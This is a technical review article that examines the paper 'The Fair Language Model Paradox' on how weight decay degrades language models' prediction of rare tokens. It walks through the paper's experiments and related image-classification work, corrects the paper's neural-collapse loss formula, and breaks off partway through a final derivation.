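# "The Fair Language Model Paradox": Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero on weight decay and rare tokens

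## The paper's claim and where it came from

*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024), by Andrea Pinto, Tomer Galanti and Randall Balestriero, is about how language models learn common and uncommon words. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train many leading models with weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling a model's internal numbers towards zero. The three authors claim that stronger weight decay makes a model much worse at predicting rare tokens but barely affects common ones. They argue that developers do not notice because the figure they watch during training is an average dominated by common tokens. Their evidence comes from models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters trained on film reviews, and a simplified mathematical model led them to the same conclusion.

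In 2024 Pinto was at MIT and ETH Zurich, Galanti at Texas A&M University and Balestriero at Brown University. The paper does not say which of them did what. They posted it on 15 October 2024 and have not revised it since. No peer-reviewed version seems to exist. ML Anthology does not list the paper among Balestriero's 63 publications (*Balestriero, Randall*) or Galanti's 27, which run up to a 2026 conference (*Galanti, Tomer*). Texas A&M's *About & Research* page still lists "rare-token depreciation bias" as a research topic of the Deep Learning Fundamentals group, which Galanti leads.

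### Tokens, loss and weight decay

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Pinto and colleagues built a vocabulary of 32,005 token types from the film reviews by byte pair encoding. This method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size, so only common words end up as single tokens. In a sample review in the paper, the tokenizer keeps "film" whole but splits "vulnerable" into "v", "ulner" and "able".

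In any language, a few words turn up constantly and most hardly ever, a regularity that linguists call Zipf's law. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that about 2,500 frequent words cover roughly 80% of the tokens in common benchmarks. Pinto and colleagues say the top 0.01% of tokens make up 95% of their text, but that must be a slip, since 0.01% of 32,005 token types is about three.

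"Rare" also has two meanings in their paper. In the sample review, they colour a token as low-frequency if it occurs fewer than 1,026 times in the data, which covers 99% of the vocabulary. In the comparisons that support their main argument, the lowest group contains tokens that occur only one to three times as the next token. They write that low-frequency tokens make up the majority of the data, but this is true only of the vocabulary, since most of the running text consists of common tokens.

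At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The cross-entropy loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, 5% gives 3, and a little under 2% gives 4.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so as to reduce this loss. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero, with a strength written λ. Pinto and colleagues state their training objective in the textbook way, as the loss plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The optimizer they ran, AdamW, works a little differently. It computes an update $u_t$ from the loss and shrinks the weights in a separate operation:

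$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,u_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. With the paper's peak learning rate of 0.00005 and λ at 1, weight decay removes 0.005% of every weight in one step. That is tiny, but it happens at every one of thousands of steps. The intuition behind the paper's claim starts with this repeated shrinking, which the model has very few chances to offset for a token that occurs only twice in the corpus.

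Researchers first adopted weight decay to keep models simple, hoping that simpler models would do better on new data. In language models, its main benefit may be different. Pinto and colleagues cite work in which it stabilises training and lowers the training loss late in a run. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, found that stronger weight decay in pretraining leaves a model better able to learn from further training. A developer who reduced weight decay to improve performance on rare tokens could therefore lose some of these other benefits.

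### Two ways to average the loss

The usual figure, the average loss, counts every position in the text equally. For $N$ positions with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_N$ it is

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i .$$

The token-balanced loss takes two steps. It averages the losses within each token type, over the $n_v$ positions where type $v$ is the correct next token, and then averages over the $V$ types:

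$$L_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\left(\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i:\,\text{type}(i)=v}\ell_i\right).$$

A type that never occurs has no average of its own, so in practice $V$ can only count the types present. Pinto and colleagues trained their models on the average loss with weight decay and used the balanced loss for measurement. The balanced loss also appears in the paper as "Per-Token Loss" and "class-balanced loss".

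In a hypothetical text of 100 tokens, the word "the" occurs 90 times with a loss of 0.1 each time, and ten rare types occur once each with a loss of 3. The average loss is (90 × 0.1 + 10 × 3) / 100 = 0.39. The balanced loss is (0.1 + 10 × 3) / 11 = 2.74. The model then gets worse at only the rare types, and their losses rise to 4.

| | Rare types at 3 | Rare types at 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
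| Average loss | 0.39 | 0.49 | +0.10 |
| Token-balanced loss | 2.74 | 3.65 | +0.91 |

The average rises by 0.10 because the rare tokens make up a tenth of the text. If they made up a thousandth, the same deterioration would add only 0.001, too little to notice on a training curve. The balanced loss also has a weakness. It gives a type that occurs once as much weight as "the", even though a single odd sentence can decide that type's score. Some rare types are also fragments like "ulner", which matter to a reader only as part of a longer word.

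### Image classes before tokens

The worry about averages goes back to research on image recognition. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) asked which classes regularization harms. Regularization is a family of techniques, including weight decay, that restrain a model so that it does better on new data. They worked mainly with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They varied the strength of one technique at a time, averaged 20 training runs per setting and measured the test accuracy of each class separately.

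Their most quoted numbers concern random cropping, a form of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), not weight decay. As the smallest permitted crop went from the full image down to 8% of it, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. When Balestriero and colleagues reused the ImageNet models on a second dataset with 10,000 classes, cropping in the original training cut accuracy on one of those classes from 70% to 30%. They also calculated that choosing the best crop setting for each ImageNet class separately would have raised overall accuracy from the standard recipe's 77.14% to 79.37%.

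They found a similar pattern for weight decay, with some classes gaining accuracy and others losing it as λ changed. For 30.3% of the classes with ResNet-50, they could reject, at 95% confidence, the hypothesis that weight decay had raised accuracy. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, the share was 78.8%. A share that large suggests that the setting did not suit the network at all, which is a different problem from lowering accuracy on a few classes to raise it on the rest.

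Rarity played no part in the 2022 study, since ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of images in each class. Pinto and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that stronger weight decay favours the more probable classes. Its experiments compared how accuracy changed across classes and did not sort the classes by frequency. The link to frequency comes from separate research on classifiers trained with very unequal classes, which also supplied the mathematics for "The Fair Language Model Paradox". Galanti had already published on how weight decay affects the inner structure of networks. The 2022 study contributed the suspicion that a good average can hide poor results in some categories, and its main stated limitation was that it covered only images.

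In *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (2023), Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Balestriero and colleagues revisited the 2022 cropping experiments with better labels and found that part of the original result shrank. ImageNet gives each photograph one correct answer, although many photographs show several things or fit several names. The new labels, which human annotators had checked, accept any plausible answer. On the 50 classes that cropping had hurt most, the average drop in accuracy was 5% with the old labels and 1% with the new ones. The number of classes that lost more than 4% fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11%. With the new labels, accuracy on "barn spider", the main example in 2022, was highest under the strongest cropping.

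Kirichenko and colleagues could also explain much of the remaining damage. A tight crop of a car may show little besides a wheel, so the classifier learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel, and accuracy on "wheel" drops. The 2022 paper had tried exempting the losing classes from cropping, without success. By this account, it had exempted the wrong classes, because accuracy on "wheel" drops when cars are cropped. A policy based on this explanation raised accuracy on the affected group by 2.5%.

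This revision covers only data augmentation. Kirichenko and colleagues did not repeat the weight-decay experiments, so their work neither confirms nor corrects the 2022 findings on weight decay. Their point about labels also applies to language, where ambiguity is normal. Many tokens could sensibly follow "I watched this film for", but the loss treats only one as correct.

### The 2025 interview and the Earth-data paper

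Balestriero discussed the token paper on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in an episode released on 23 April 2025. According to the transcript, Podchaser's *Prof. Randall Balestriero* (2025), he brought it up a little after the ten-minute mark, during a conversation about a different result, that for some classification tasks, such as telling a good review from a bad one, a model trained from scratch can do about as well as one that first learned to predict text. He used the token paper to explain why learning to predict text takes so many resources. He said that rare tokens are hard to train on and take very long, which makes the process "very wasteful", and that if they are no use for the task, "you actually don't need to capture it at all".

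He did not mention weight decay or fairness in that passage, so the interview is the wrong source to cite for the weight-decay claim. His emphasis is also nearly the opposite of the paper's, which presents poor prediction of rare tokens as a harm that developers should fix. The two positions are compatible, because a model that answers questions about medicines needs rare words that a sentiment classifier can mostly do without.

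A few minutes later he went further and called tokens too fine a unit for judging what a model understands. He argued that nobody can guess the number in a sentence about watching a movie for so many minutes, and that a model doesn't need to guess it to understand that somebody watched a movie. The sample review in the token paper opens with a similar detail, a viewer who watched a film for 45 minutes. His argument affects how to read a token-balanced loss, because part of the loss on any token, rare or common, is uncertainty that no training setting can remove. Only the part that changes with λ can count against weight decay.

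In the same episode, Balestriero discussed work that applies the complaint about averages to geographic locations. In *No Location Left Behind*, Cai and Balestriero (2025) studied networks that take a position on the globe and return a value for it, such as its temperature or whether it is land or sea. They cite the image studies of 2022 and 2023 as their reason for looking beyond the average, and they built a dataset that labels each location by features such as landmass size and distance from the coast.

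Increasing the training samples from 5,000 to 30,000 reduced a leading method's overall cross-entropy loss from 0.16 to 0.10, but its loss on islands fell only from 2.74 to 2.51. Assigning 50% probability each to land and sea would give a loss of 0.69, so the model did much worse than guessing on islands because it was confident in wrong answers. Across the settings that Cai and Balestriero tried, those that did better on land in general tended to do worse on islands, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.88, so tuning could make the island results even worse.

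They traced much of this to how the method encodes positions. It adds up smooth waves that each span the whole globe, and such waves cannot easily represent something small and sharp-edged. When they replaced the waves with wavelets, which are functions concentrated in one area, the correlation between land and island performance became positive.

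## The training experiments and their numbers

Pinto and colleagues trained four language models: Apple's OpenELM with 270 million and 3 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion. They trained them on film reviews from IMDB, a collection researchers normally use to test whether a program can tell good reviews from bad ones. They dropped the labels and kept the 25,000 training reviews as plain text. An extended set adds the unlabelled reviews, for 75,000 in all.

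Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero do not say whether the models started from random weights or from the weights Apple and Alibaba had published. Random weights are more likely, because the published models use different vocabularies from the one the authors built.

Each run lasted 10,000 steps, with 64 sequences per step. The learning rate for AdamW rose to 0.00005 over the first ten steps and then fell along a cosine curve. The researchers tried values of λ from 0 to 2, repeated each setting with five random seeds and took token-level measurements every 100 steps. Models under a billion parameters were trained on sequences of 128 tokens and larger ones on sequences of 64, so comparisons between small and large models also reflect a difference in context length.

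### Sorting tokens by frequency

To compare rare and common tokens, Pinto and colleagues sorted the token types by frequency into ten groups, with boundaries at powers of 3. The first group contains types that occur one to three times as the next token, the second contains those that occur three to nine times, and the tenth contains those that occur 19,683 to 59,049 times. Their examples of rare tokens are the fragments "pilgr" and "cron".

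The tenth group, which holds the most common tokens, contains only "the" and two punctuation marks. The paper's opening graph compares this group with the first one as λ increases. The line for common tokens stays nearly flat, which shows only that weight decay had little effect on the prediction of "the" and those two marks. A later graph is better evidence because it covers all the groups. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0, the loss rises most for the rarest tokens and hardly at all for the most common, on both sets of reviews.

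These counts confirm that the paper's figure of 95% for the top 0.01% of tokens is a mistake. The top 0.01% is three token types, which occur at most 59,049 times each, or about 177,000 times in total. If those were 95% of the text, the 25,000 reviews would average seven tokens each, but the sample review in the paper has about 80.

Another graph gives a more believable figure. As the vocabulary grows, the share of types left over after the most common ones have covered 95% of the text levels off at about 85%. In a vocabulary of 32,005 types, the most common 15%, or about 4,800 types, would therefore cover 95% of the text. Type frequencies are still very unequal, and the loss results do not depend on the mistake.

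### The results for five strengths of weight decay

Pinto and colleagues give exact results in only one table, and they don't name the model or the review set used for it. They show the other runs only in graphs. The bottom row of the table below is the difference between the two losses.

| Weight decay λ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
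| Token-balanced loss | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.163 |
| Token-balanced perplexity | 1.069 | 1.073 | 1.081 | 1.095 | 1.177 |
| Accuracy | 98.80% | 98.78% | 98.78% | 98.76% | 98.71% |
| Gap between the losses | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.095 |

The token-balanced loss is higher than the average loss even without weight decay, so rare tokens were already harder for the models to fit. As λ goes from 0 to 1.0, the gap between the two losses grows about sixfold. The standard deviation across seeds is at most 0.004 for either loss, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This widening gap is the paper's best evidence that weight decay affects rare tokens more. About three quarters of the rise in the token-balanced loss comes between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.0.

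Language models are usually trained with a weight decay of 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025). At that value in Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero's experiments, the average loss is 0.001 higher than without weight decay and the token-balanced loss is 0.004 higher, differences that few developers would care about.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so that row repeats the token-balanced loss in another unit. Accuracy is more informative. It falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the models still ranked the right token first almost every time and mostly just gave it less probability. A token-balanced loss of 0.066 corresponds to a typical probability of 94% for the right token, and 0.163 to 85%. A drop of that size will rarely change the output of a program that always picks the most probable token.

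Pinto and colleagues call the average loss "largely unchanged" across levels of weight decay. That is fair up to λ = 0.3, where the average has risen by only 0.003. By λ = 1.0 it has risen by a third, far more than the variation between seeds. Anyone who compared the final figures would notice this rise, but it would be invisible on a full training curve, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,005 token types starts at about 10.4 nats.

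Calling the harm silent is also a problem because the average loss and the token-balanced loss both rise with every increase in λ in the table. A developer who chose λ by the lowest average loss would pick zero, which is also the best setting for rare tokens. The average would mislead only if it improved or stayed level while the token-balanced loss got worse. That did not happen in this table, but it could elsewhere, since developers have other reasons to use weight decay, such as stable training.

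It is also unclear how the authors pooled their measurements. They define the token-balanced loss over a single batch, the 64 sequences that a model processes in one step. A batch contains at most about 8,000 predictions, too few to cover the vocabulary, and a token that occurs once in the small review set appears in roughly one batch in 390. The published figures must therefore either combine many batches or leave out most of the rarest tokens.

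### Learning speed

Pinto and colleagues also give each token a learning speed between 0 and 1. They report that the models learned common tokens faster, and that stronger weight decay lowered learning speed, most of all for rare tokens.

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero refer to learning speed "as defined earlier", but the paper doesn't define it. They describe the comparison as λ = 0 against λ = 1 in the text, but as 0.1 against 1.0 in the graph's caption.

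Without a definition of the speed score, the result could mean two things. If the score measures how soon a token's loss drops below a fixed threshold, a setting that ends with a higher loss would tend to get a lower speed as well, and the result would add little to the loss figures. If it measures how quickly each token approaches its own final loss, slower learning would be a separate finding. A model probably does learn common tokens sooner, since it sees them thousands of times more often, but nobody can reproduce the reported effect of weight decay on speed from the paper alone.

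### Memorization or prediction?

All the language-model figures are losses on the training text. In 10,000 steps of 64 reviews, a model processes 640,000 reviews. If each review forms one sequence, that is about 25 passes over the small set and between eight and nine over the extended one. Splitting long reviews into several sequences would reduce the number of passes.

The losses are far too low for predicting new text, which means the film-review models had largely memorized their reviews. An average loss of 0.051 corresponds to a typical probability of 95% for the correct next token. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model on web text and reached a loss of about 2.56 on held-out text, a probability of about 8%. The two experiments used different texts and vocabularies, but that cannot explain a fiftyfold difference in loss.

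The models had more than enough capacity to memorize the small set. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 270 million parameters can hold about 970 million bits. With at most 128 tokens from each review, the small set has no more than 3.2 million tokens. Identifying one of 32,005 token types takes about 15 bits, so the whole set needs at most 48 million bits, about a twentieth of the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on real text memorize until they run out of capacity and only then begin to learn more general patterns.

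The main table reports training loss, so it shows how weight decay affects memorization. A token that occurs once in the small dataset came up about 25 times during training, always in the same review and after the same words. With λ at 1.0, the model assigned such tokens lower probability. The training loss doesn't show whether the model would also do worse on the same tokens in a new review, because a looser fit to the training text can go with better predictions elsewhere.

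Other researchers have seen this on repeated web text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) got their best held-out losses with λ between 0.8 and 3.2. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that λ = 1.0 cut their measure of overfitting by about 70% compared with 0.1, although it raised the loss when the model saw the text only once. Both groups measured average losses, so rare tokens could still have suffered in their runs.

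Pinto and colleagues note that developers typically train large language models in a single pass, and they cite work in which training and validation losses stay close together. That would be a good reason to rely on the training loss in a single-pass experiment, but not when the model makes about 25 passes over the same reviews. IMDB has a separate test split, and measuring the token-balanced loss on those reviews would have tested the claim much more directly.

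### How strong the weight decay really was

The strongest weight decay in the table, λ = 1.0, is ten times the usual value, but its effect per step was somewhat weaker than in ordinary pretraining. The learning rate was so low that it removed at most 0.005% of each weight per step. In *OpenELM*, Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues (2024) used λ = 0.1 with much higher learning rates for pretraining, and their weight decay removed 0.053% per step from the 270-million-parameter model and 0.012% from the 3-billion-parameter model.

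Over a whole run the difference is much larger. If a weight gets no updates from the loss, the share of it that remains after $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda)\;\approx\;e^{-\bar{\eta}\lambda T},$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\bar{\eta}$ is its average over the run. Assuming that the cosine curve ends at zero, the average is half the peak, or 0.000025. With λ = 1.0 and 10,000 steps, the exponent is −0.25, so 78% of the weight remains and 22% is gone.

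| Training run | λ | Peak learning rate | Steps | Share of the weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 10,000 | 97.5% |
| Film reviews | 1.0 | 0.00005 | 10,000 | 78% |
| OpenELM 3B, original | 0.1 | 0.0012 | 350,000 | less than a billionth |
| OpenELM 270M, original | 0.1 | 0.0053 | 350,000 | practically nothing |

The 22% is only a reference point, because the loss also updates a rare token's output weights, lowering the token's score a little whenever another token is the correct answer. Still, the calculation shows how far these runs are from ordinary pretraining, where weight decay has time to erase the starting weights completely. The λ = 0.1 column is also a poor guide to what 0.1 does in practice, since the same λ shrank weights about a hundred times faster per step in Apple's smaller model.

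The experiment could therefore understate the problem. A token that occurs twice in the small review set came up about once every 200 steps, and in that time weight decay at λ = 1.0 removed at most 1% of a weight. In a single pass over a huge corpus, a rare token might not appear for 10,000 steps. At the average rate in the original training of OpenELM 270M, weight decay would remove about 95% of a weight that got no other updates in that time. Only longer runs could show how much of this loss a real model's other updates would offset.

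### An image test with held-out data

The paper contains one experiment on held-out data, but it uses images. Pinto and colleagues trained ResNet9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs in each of ten classes. They also made an unequal version by keeping 91 images of one class, 142 of the next and so on up to the full 5,000. They measured test accuracy for each class at several strengths of weight decay.

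Accuracy was fairly uniform across classes of equal size, and strong weight decay lowered it by similar amounts for all of them. When class sizes differed, the network did worse on the smaller classes, and stronger weight decay widened the gap. This experiment tested the effect of class size directly, which the 2022 ImageNet study did not do.

The comparison is flawed because the two versions differ in size as well as balance. The unequal version contains 13,765 images and the equal one 50,000. A third version with about 1,376 images of every class would have separated the two effects. The paper shows the results only as lines on a graph, without numbers for the individual classes.

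The CIFAR-10 test is also much less imbalanced than language. Its largest class is 55 times the size of its smallest, while tokens in the top frequency group of the reviews occur at least 6,500 times as often as those in the bottom group. A classifier can learn a good deal about a class from 91 different photographs, but a language model has only one example of a token that occurs once, however many times it trains on that review. The image test makes it more plausible that weight decay can harm rare categories on new data, but Pinto and colleagues report no equivalent test on text.

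## The mathematical argument and a correction to it

Pinto and colleagues also argue from a simplified mathematical model whose best solution has an exact formula. In that solution, weight decay harms rare tokens more than common ones. Their formula for the loss is wrong, but the theorem behind it yields a correct one that supports the same conclusion. How far this result applies to real language models is less clear, because the simplified model differs from them in several important ways.

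### The unconstrained features model

A language model turns the text before each position into a list of $d$ numbers, the representation $h$, where $d$ is the model's width. It also has a list of $d$ output weights, $w_k$, for each token type $k$. The product $w_k^\top h$ is the token's score, and the softmax function converts the scores of all tokens into probabilities.

The layers that compute $h$ are too complicated to analyze exactly, so the unconstrained features model leaves them out and treats the representation at each training position as a free variable. The justification is that a large enough network could produce almost any representation.

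Mathematicians use this model to explain neural collapse, a pattern in image classifiers trained until they make almost no errors. The representations of all images in a class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. When some classes have far more examples than others, the classes with too few examples can get identical output weights, so the network cannot tell them apart. Fang and colleagues described this effect, called minority collapse, in 2021.

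Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, solved the version that Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero use. With both penalties set to λ, the objective is

$$\min_{W,\;H\ge 0}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{V}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell(Wh_{k,i},\,k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|H\|^2 .$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions in the text, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $n_k$ is the number of positions where token $k$ comes next. $W$ contains the output weights and $H$ the representations, whose entries cannot be negative. The last two terms penalize the sum of the squared entries of $W$ and $H$.

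The theorem requires a width of at least $V$. At every global minimum, all positions followed by the same token then share one representation, and the representations for different tokens are at right angles. The score of the correct token exceeds every other score by the margin

$$M_k=\log\left[(V-1)\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_k}}{\lambda N}\sqrt{\frac{V}{V-1}}-1\right)\right],$$

or by zero if this expression is negative or undefined. The margin is zero when

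$$n_k\;\le\;N^2\lambda^2\,\frac{V}{V-1}.$$

Below this threshold, the token's representation in the solution is the zero vector, so every type in the vocabulary gets the same probability, $1/V$. Pinto and colleagues print the last fraction upside down, which makes no practical difference with 32,005 types.

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, studied the model without the ban on negative entries. For two groups of classes, one large and one small, they found nearly the same threshold, $n_k < N^2\lambda^2$, so the threshold does not depend on that ban.

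### The error in Proposition 5.1

In their Proposition 5.1, Pinto and colleagues give the loss on token $k$ at the global minimum as

$$\log\left(\sum_{j=1}^{V}\exp\frac{M_j}{V^2}\right)-M_k .$$

This formula cannot be right, because it can give a negative value and a cross-entropy loss is never below zero. Each $M_j/V^2$ is practically zero, so the first term is close to $\log V$. The margin $M_k$ exceeds $\log V$ when the correct token's probability is above about one half. For a token with a probability of 94% in a vocabulary of 32,005, the formula gives about −2.75 nats, while the true loss is 0.06.

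The mistake is in the proof in the paper's appendix. Dang and colleagues' theorem gives the correct token a score of $(V-1)M_k/V$ and every other token a score of $-M_k/V$. The proof instead gives the correct token $M_k$ and the others $M_j/V^2$. It then uses $M_j/V^2$ for every token, including the correct one, in the softmax denominator. The denominator no longer includes the numerator as a term, so the "probability" can exceed 1.

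With the theorem's own scores, the loss is

$$\ell_k=-\log\frac{e^{(V-1)M_k/V}}{e^{(V-1)M_k/V}+(V-1)e^{-M_k/V}}=\log\left(1+(V-1)e^{-M_k}\right).$$

To bring in λ, let $a_k=N\sqrt{(V-1)/(V n_k)}$, which is larger for rarer tokens. The definition of the margin then becomes $e^{M_k}=(V-1)\left(\frac{1}{\lambda a_k}-1\right)$. Substituting this gives

$$\ell_k=-\log(1-\lambda a_k)=-\log\left(1-\lambda N\sqrt{\frac{V-1}{V n_k}}\right).$$

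The probability of the correct token is therefore $1-\lambda a_k$. It falls short of 1 by $\lambda a_k$, which is proportional to $\lambda$ and to $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, so a token that occurs one hundredth as often has ten times the shortfall.

The square root comes from a trade-off between the loss and the penalty. Raising the margin of token $k$ reduces the average loss by $(n_k/N)(1-p_k)$ per unit of margin, where $p_k$ is the token's current probability. It also requires longer output weights and longer representations at $n_k$ positions. When the increase is divided between the two to keep the penalty as small as possible, the penalty rises by $\lambda\sqrt{n_k(V-1)/V}$ per unit. The reduction in loss grows with $n_k$ but the penalty grows only with its square root, so a larger margin gives more benefit relative to the penalty for common tokens. At the optimum, the reduction in loss equals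 the increase in penalty, which gives the same shortfall as before.

For any token above the threshold, the derivative with respect to λ is

$$\frac{d\ell_k}{d\lambda}=\frac{a_k}{1-\lambda a_k}.$$

This expression increases with $a_k$, so the loss rises faster for rarer tokens, as Pinto and colleagues concluded. Their derivative contains the same expression plus two terms that do not depend on the token's frequency, so they ranked the tokens correctly despite using the wrong loss formula.

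### A worked example

Suppose a text has 1,000,000 positions. Fifty token types occur 10,000 times each, 4,000 types occur 100 times each, and 100,000 types occur once. The vocabulary has 104,050 types, and those that occur once make up a tenth of the text. The corrected formula gives these losses:

| | λ = 0.0000001 | λ = 0.0000005 | λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types occurring 10,000 times | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
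| Types occurring 100 times | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.105 |
| Types occurring once | 0.105 | 0.693 | 11.55 |
| Average loss | 0.015 | 0.092 | 1.20 |
| Token-balanced loss | 0.10 | 0.67 | 11.1 |

Between the first two columns, the probability of the correct token falls from 90% to 50% for types that occur once, but only from 99.9% to 99.5% for the most common types. The gap between the average and the balanced loss widens from 0.09 to 0.58 nats, although both losses grow about sixfold. Under the formula, all losses are roughly proportional to λ while they are small, so the harm to rare tokens is disproportionate mostly in absolute terms, not relative ones.

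In the last column, the types that occur once fall below the threshold, and the solution no longer fits them. Their loss jumps to $\log V$, or 11.55 nats. The average loss jumps too, to thirteen times its previous value, so a developer would notice.

Few tokens, if any, were abandoned in the film-review experiments. An abandoned token would have a loss of about 10.4 nats, but the balanced loss was 0.163 at λ = 1.0, so at most 1.6% of the token types measured could have been abandoned.

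### A model wider than its vocabulary

The theorem requires a width of at least $V$ because it places the representations for different tokens at right angles to one another, and a space of $d$ dimensions contains at most $d$ such directions. None of the four models in the experiments could meet this condition. With a width of 32,005, the output weights alone would number about a billion, more than all the parameters of either of the two smaller models. A single layer would add several more matrices whose size grows with the square of the width, which rules out the 1.5-billion and 3-billion parameter models too.

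When the vocabulary is larger than the width, tokens have to share directions, so raising the score of one token also affects the scores of others. Dang and colleagues say their work does not address this case. Rare tokens could fare worse than the formula predicts if common tokens take up most of the available space, or better if they share directions with similar common tokens.

### What the penalty acts on

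The λ in the theorem also differs from the λ in the experiments. No token can occur more than $N$ times, so at λ = 0.1 the theorem would imply that a model fails to learn every token in any text longer than 100 positions. But the film-review models trained with that setting gave the correct token a typical probability of about 95%.

The mismatch arises because the simplified model penalizes the representation at each position separately, while ordinary weight decay acts on the shared weights that compute all the representations. With separate penalties, if the text doubles in length and every token keeps its share, the shortfall in each token's probability grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Dang and colleagues note that with enough data even the most common classes collapse. Either effect would be surprising in a language model trained on more text at a fixed weight decay.

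Hong and Ling tested their threshold on an image classifier with the optimizer's weight decay turned off and a direct penalty on the last-layer representations. The threshold held under those conditions, but they also report regimes in which real networks differ noticeably from the theory.

The experiments also used AdamW, which rescales the loss gradient for each weight but not the weight decay. The theorem puts the penalty in the objective, where an adaptive optimizer would rescale it along with the loss gradient. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in more than 3,900 training runs on image classifiers. Neural collapse often emerged with Adam, which includes the penalty in the gradient, but not with AdamW.

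One of their measures corresponds to a prediction of Dang and colleagues' theorem, that the output weights of all classes add up to zero. For a ResNet9 trained on pictures of clothing, the size of this sum ended at 0.0002 with plain gradient descent, 0.34 with Adam and 5.33 with AdamW. The AdamW value was larger than at the start of training. They did not examine rare classes in these runs, so the results do not show whether AdamW is better or worse for those classes. The results do suggest that a model trained with AdamW will not settle into the solution the corrected formula describes.

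### When the next token is uncertain

In the simplified model, every position has its own representation and one correct next token, so with little weight decay the probability of that token can approach 100%. This is close to what happens in training for long contexts. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out that almost all long contexts are unique, so a model is trained on each with only one continuation. The assumption of one correct next token fails for the first few words of a text, where many reviews begin alike and then diverge. Zhao and colleagues also expect training to behave differently when a model is trained on fresh text only once, as in most pretraining.

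In one of their experiments on small artificial languages, the input described a colour and a shape, and each combination had its own label. Around the 30th pass over the training data, the networks represented inputs that shared a colour or a shape as similar. By the 10,000th pass, most of this similarity had gone, and the representations depended mainly on the label. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero's models made about 25 passes over the small review set, and nobody measured whether their representations had collapsed. If they had not collapsed, a rare token may still have benefited from what the model had learned about similar contexts, which the unconstrained features model rules out.

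On new text, several next tokens are usually possible, and their probabilities depend on the context. Suppose "film" has a probability of 60% after one phrase and 10% after another. A model that predicts both probabilities correctly must represent the two phrases differently, even if "film" comes next both times, so it cannot have the theorem's single representation per token.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured how far published language models are from that state. In 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, differences between the representations of positions followed by the same token made up 79–91% of the total variance, apart from one outlier at 69%. Under full collapse, the figure would be zero.

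Abrahao also proved a lower limit on the spread for a category of two tokens, $a$ and $b$:

$$D\;\ge\;\frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I .$$

$D$ is the average squared distance of the category's representations from their mean, and $\bar q$ is the average probability of $a$ when the choice is between the two tokens. $I$ measures, in nats, how much the context reveals about that choice, and $R$ limits how far apart the two tokens' output weights can be. If the context affects the choice, $I$ is positive, so the representations must spread out. The version for larger categories is still a conjecture.

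The inequality guarantees only a small spread when one of the tokens is rare. If both are equally common and the context determines which one appears, the minimum spread is about $2.8/R^2$. If $a$ accounts for only 1% of cases, the minimum is about $0.009/R^2$, some 300 times smaller. Abrahao's result therefore undermines the collapsed solution behind the formula, but it doesn't show that rare tokens are safe from weight decay.

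A different part of the same paper gives a new reason to suspect harm. For a category of $m$ token types with average output weights $\bar w$, the penalty on the output weights splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_{c}\|w_c\|^2=m\,\|\bar w\|^2+\sum_c\|w_c-\bar w\|^2 .$$

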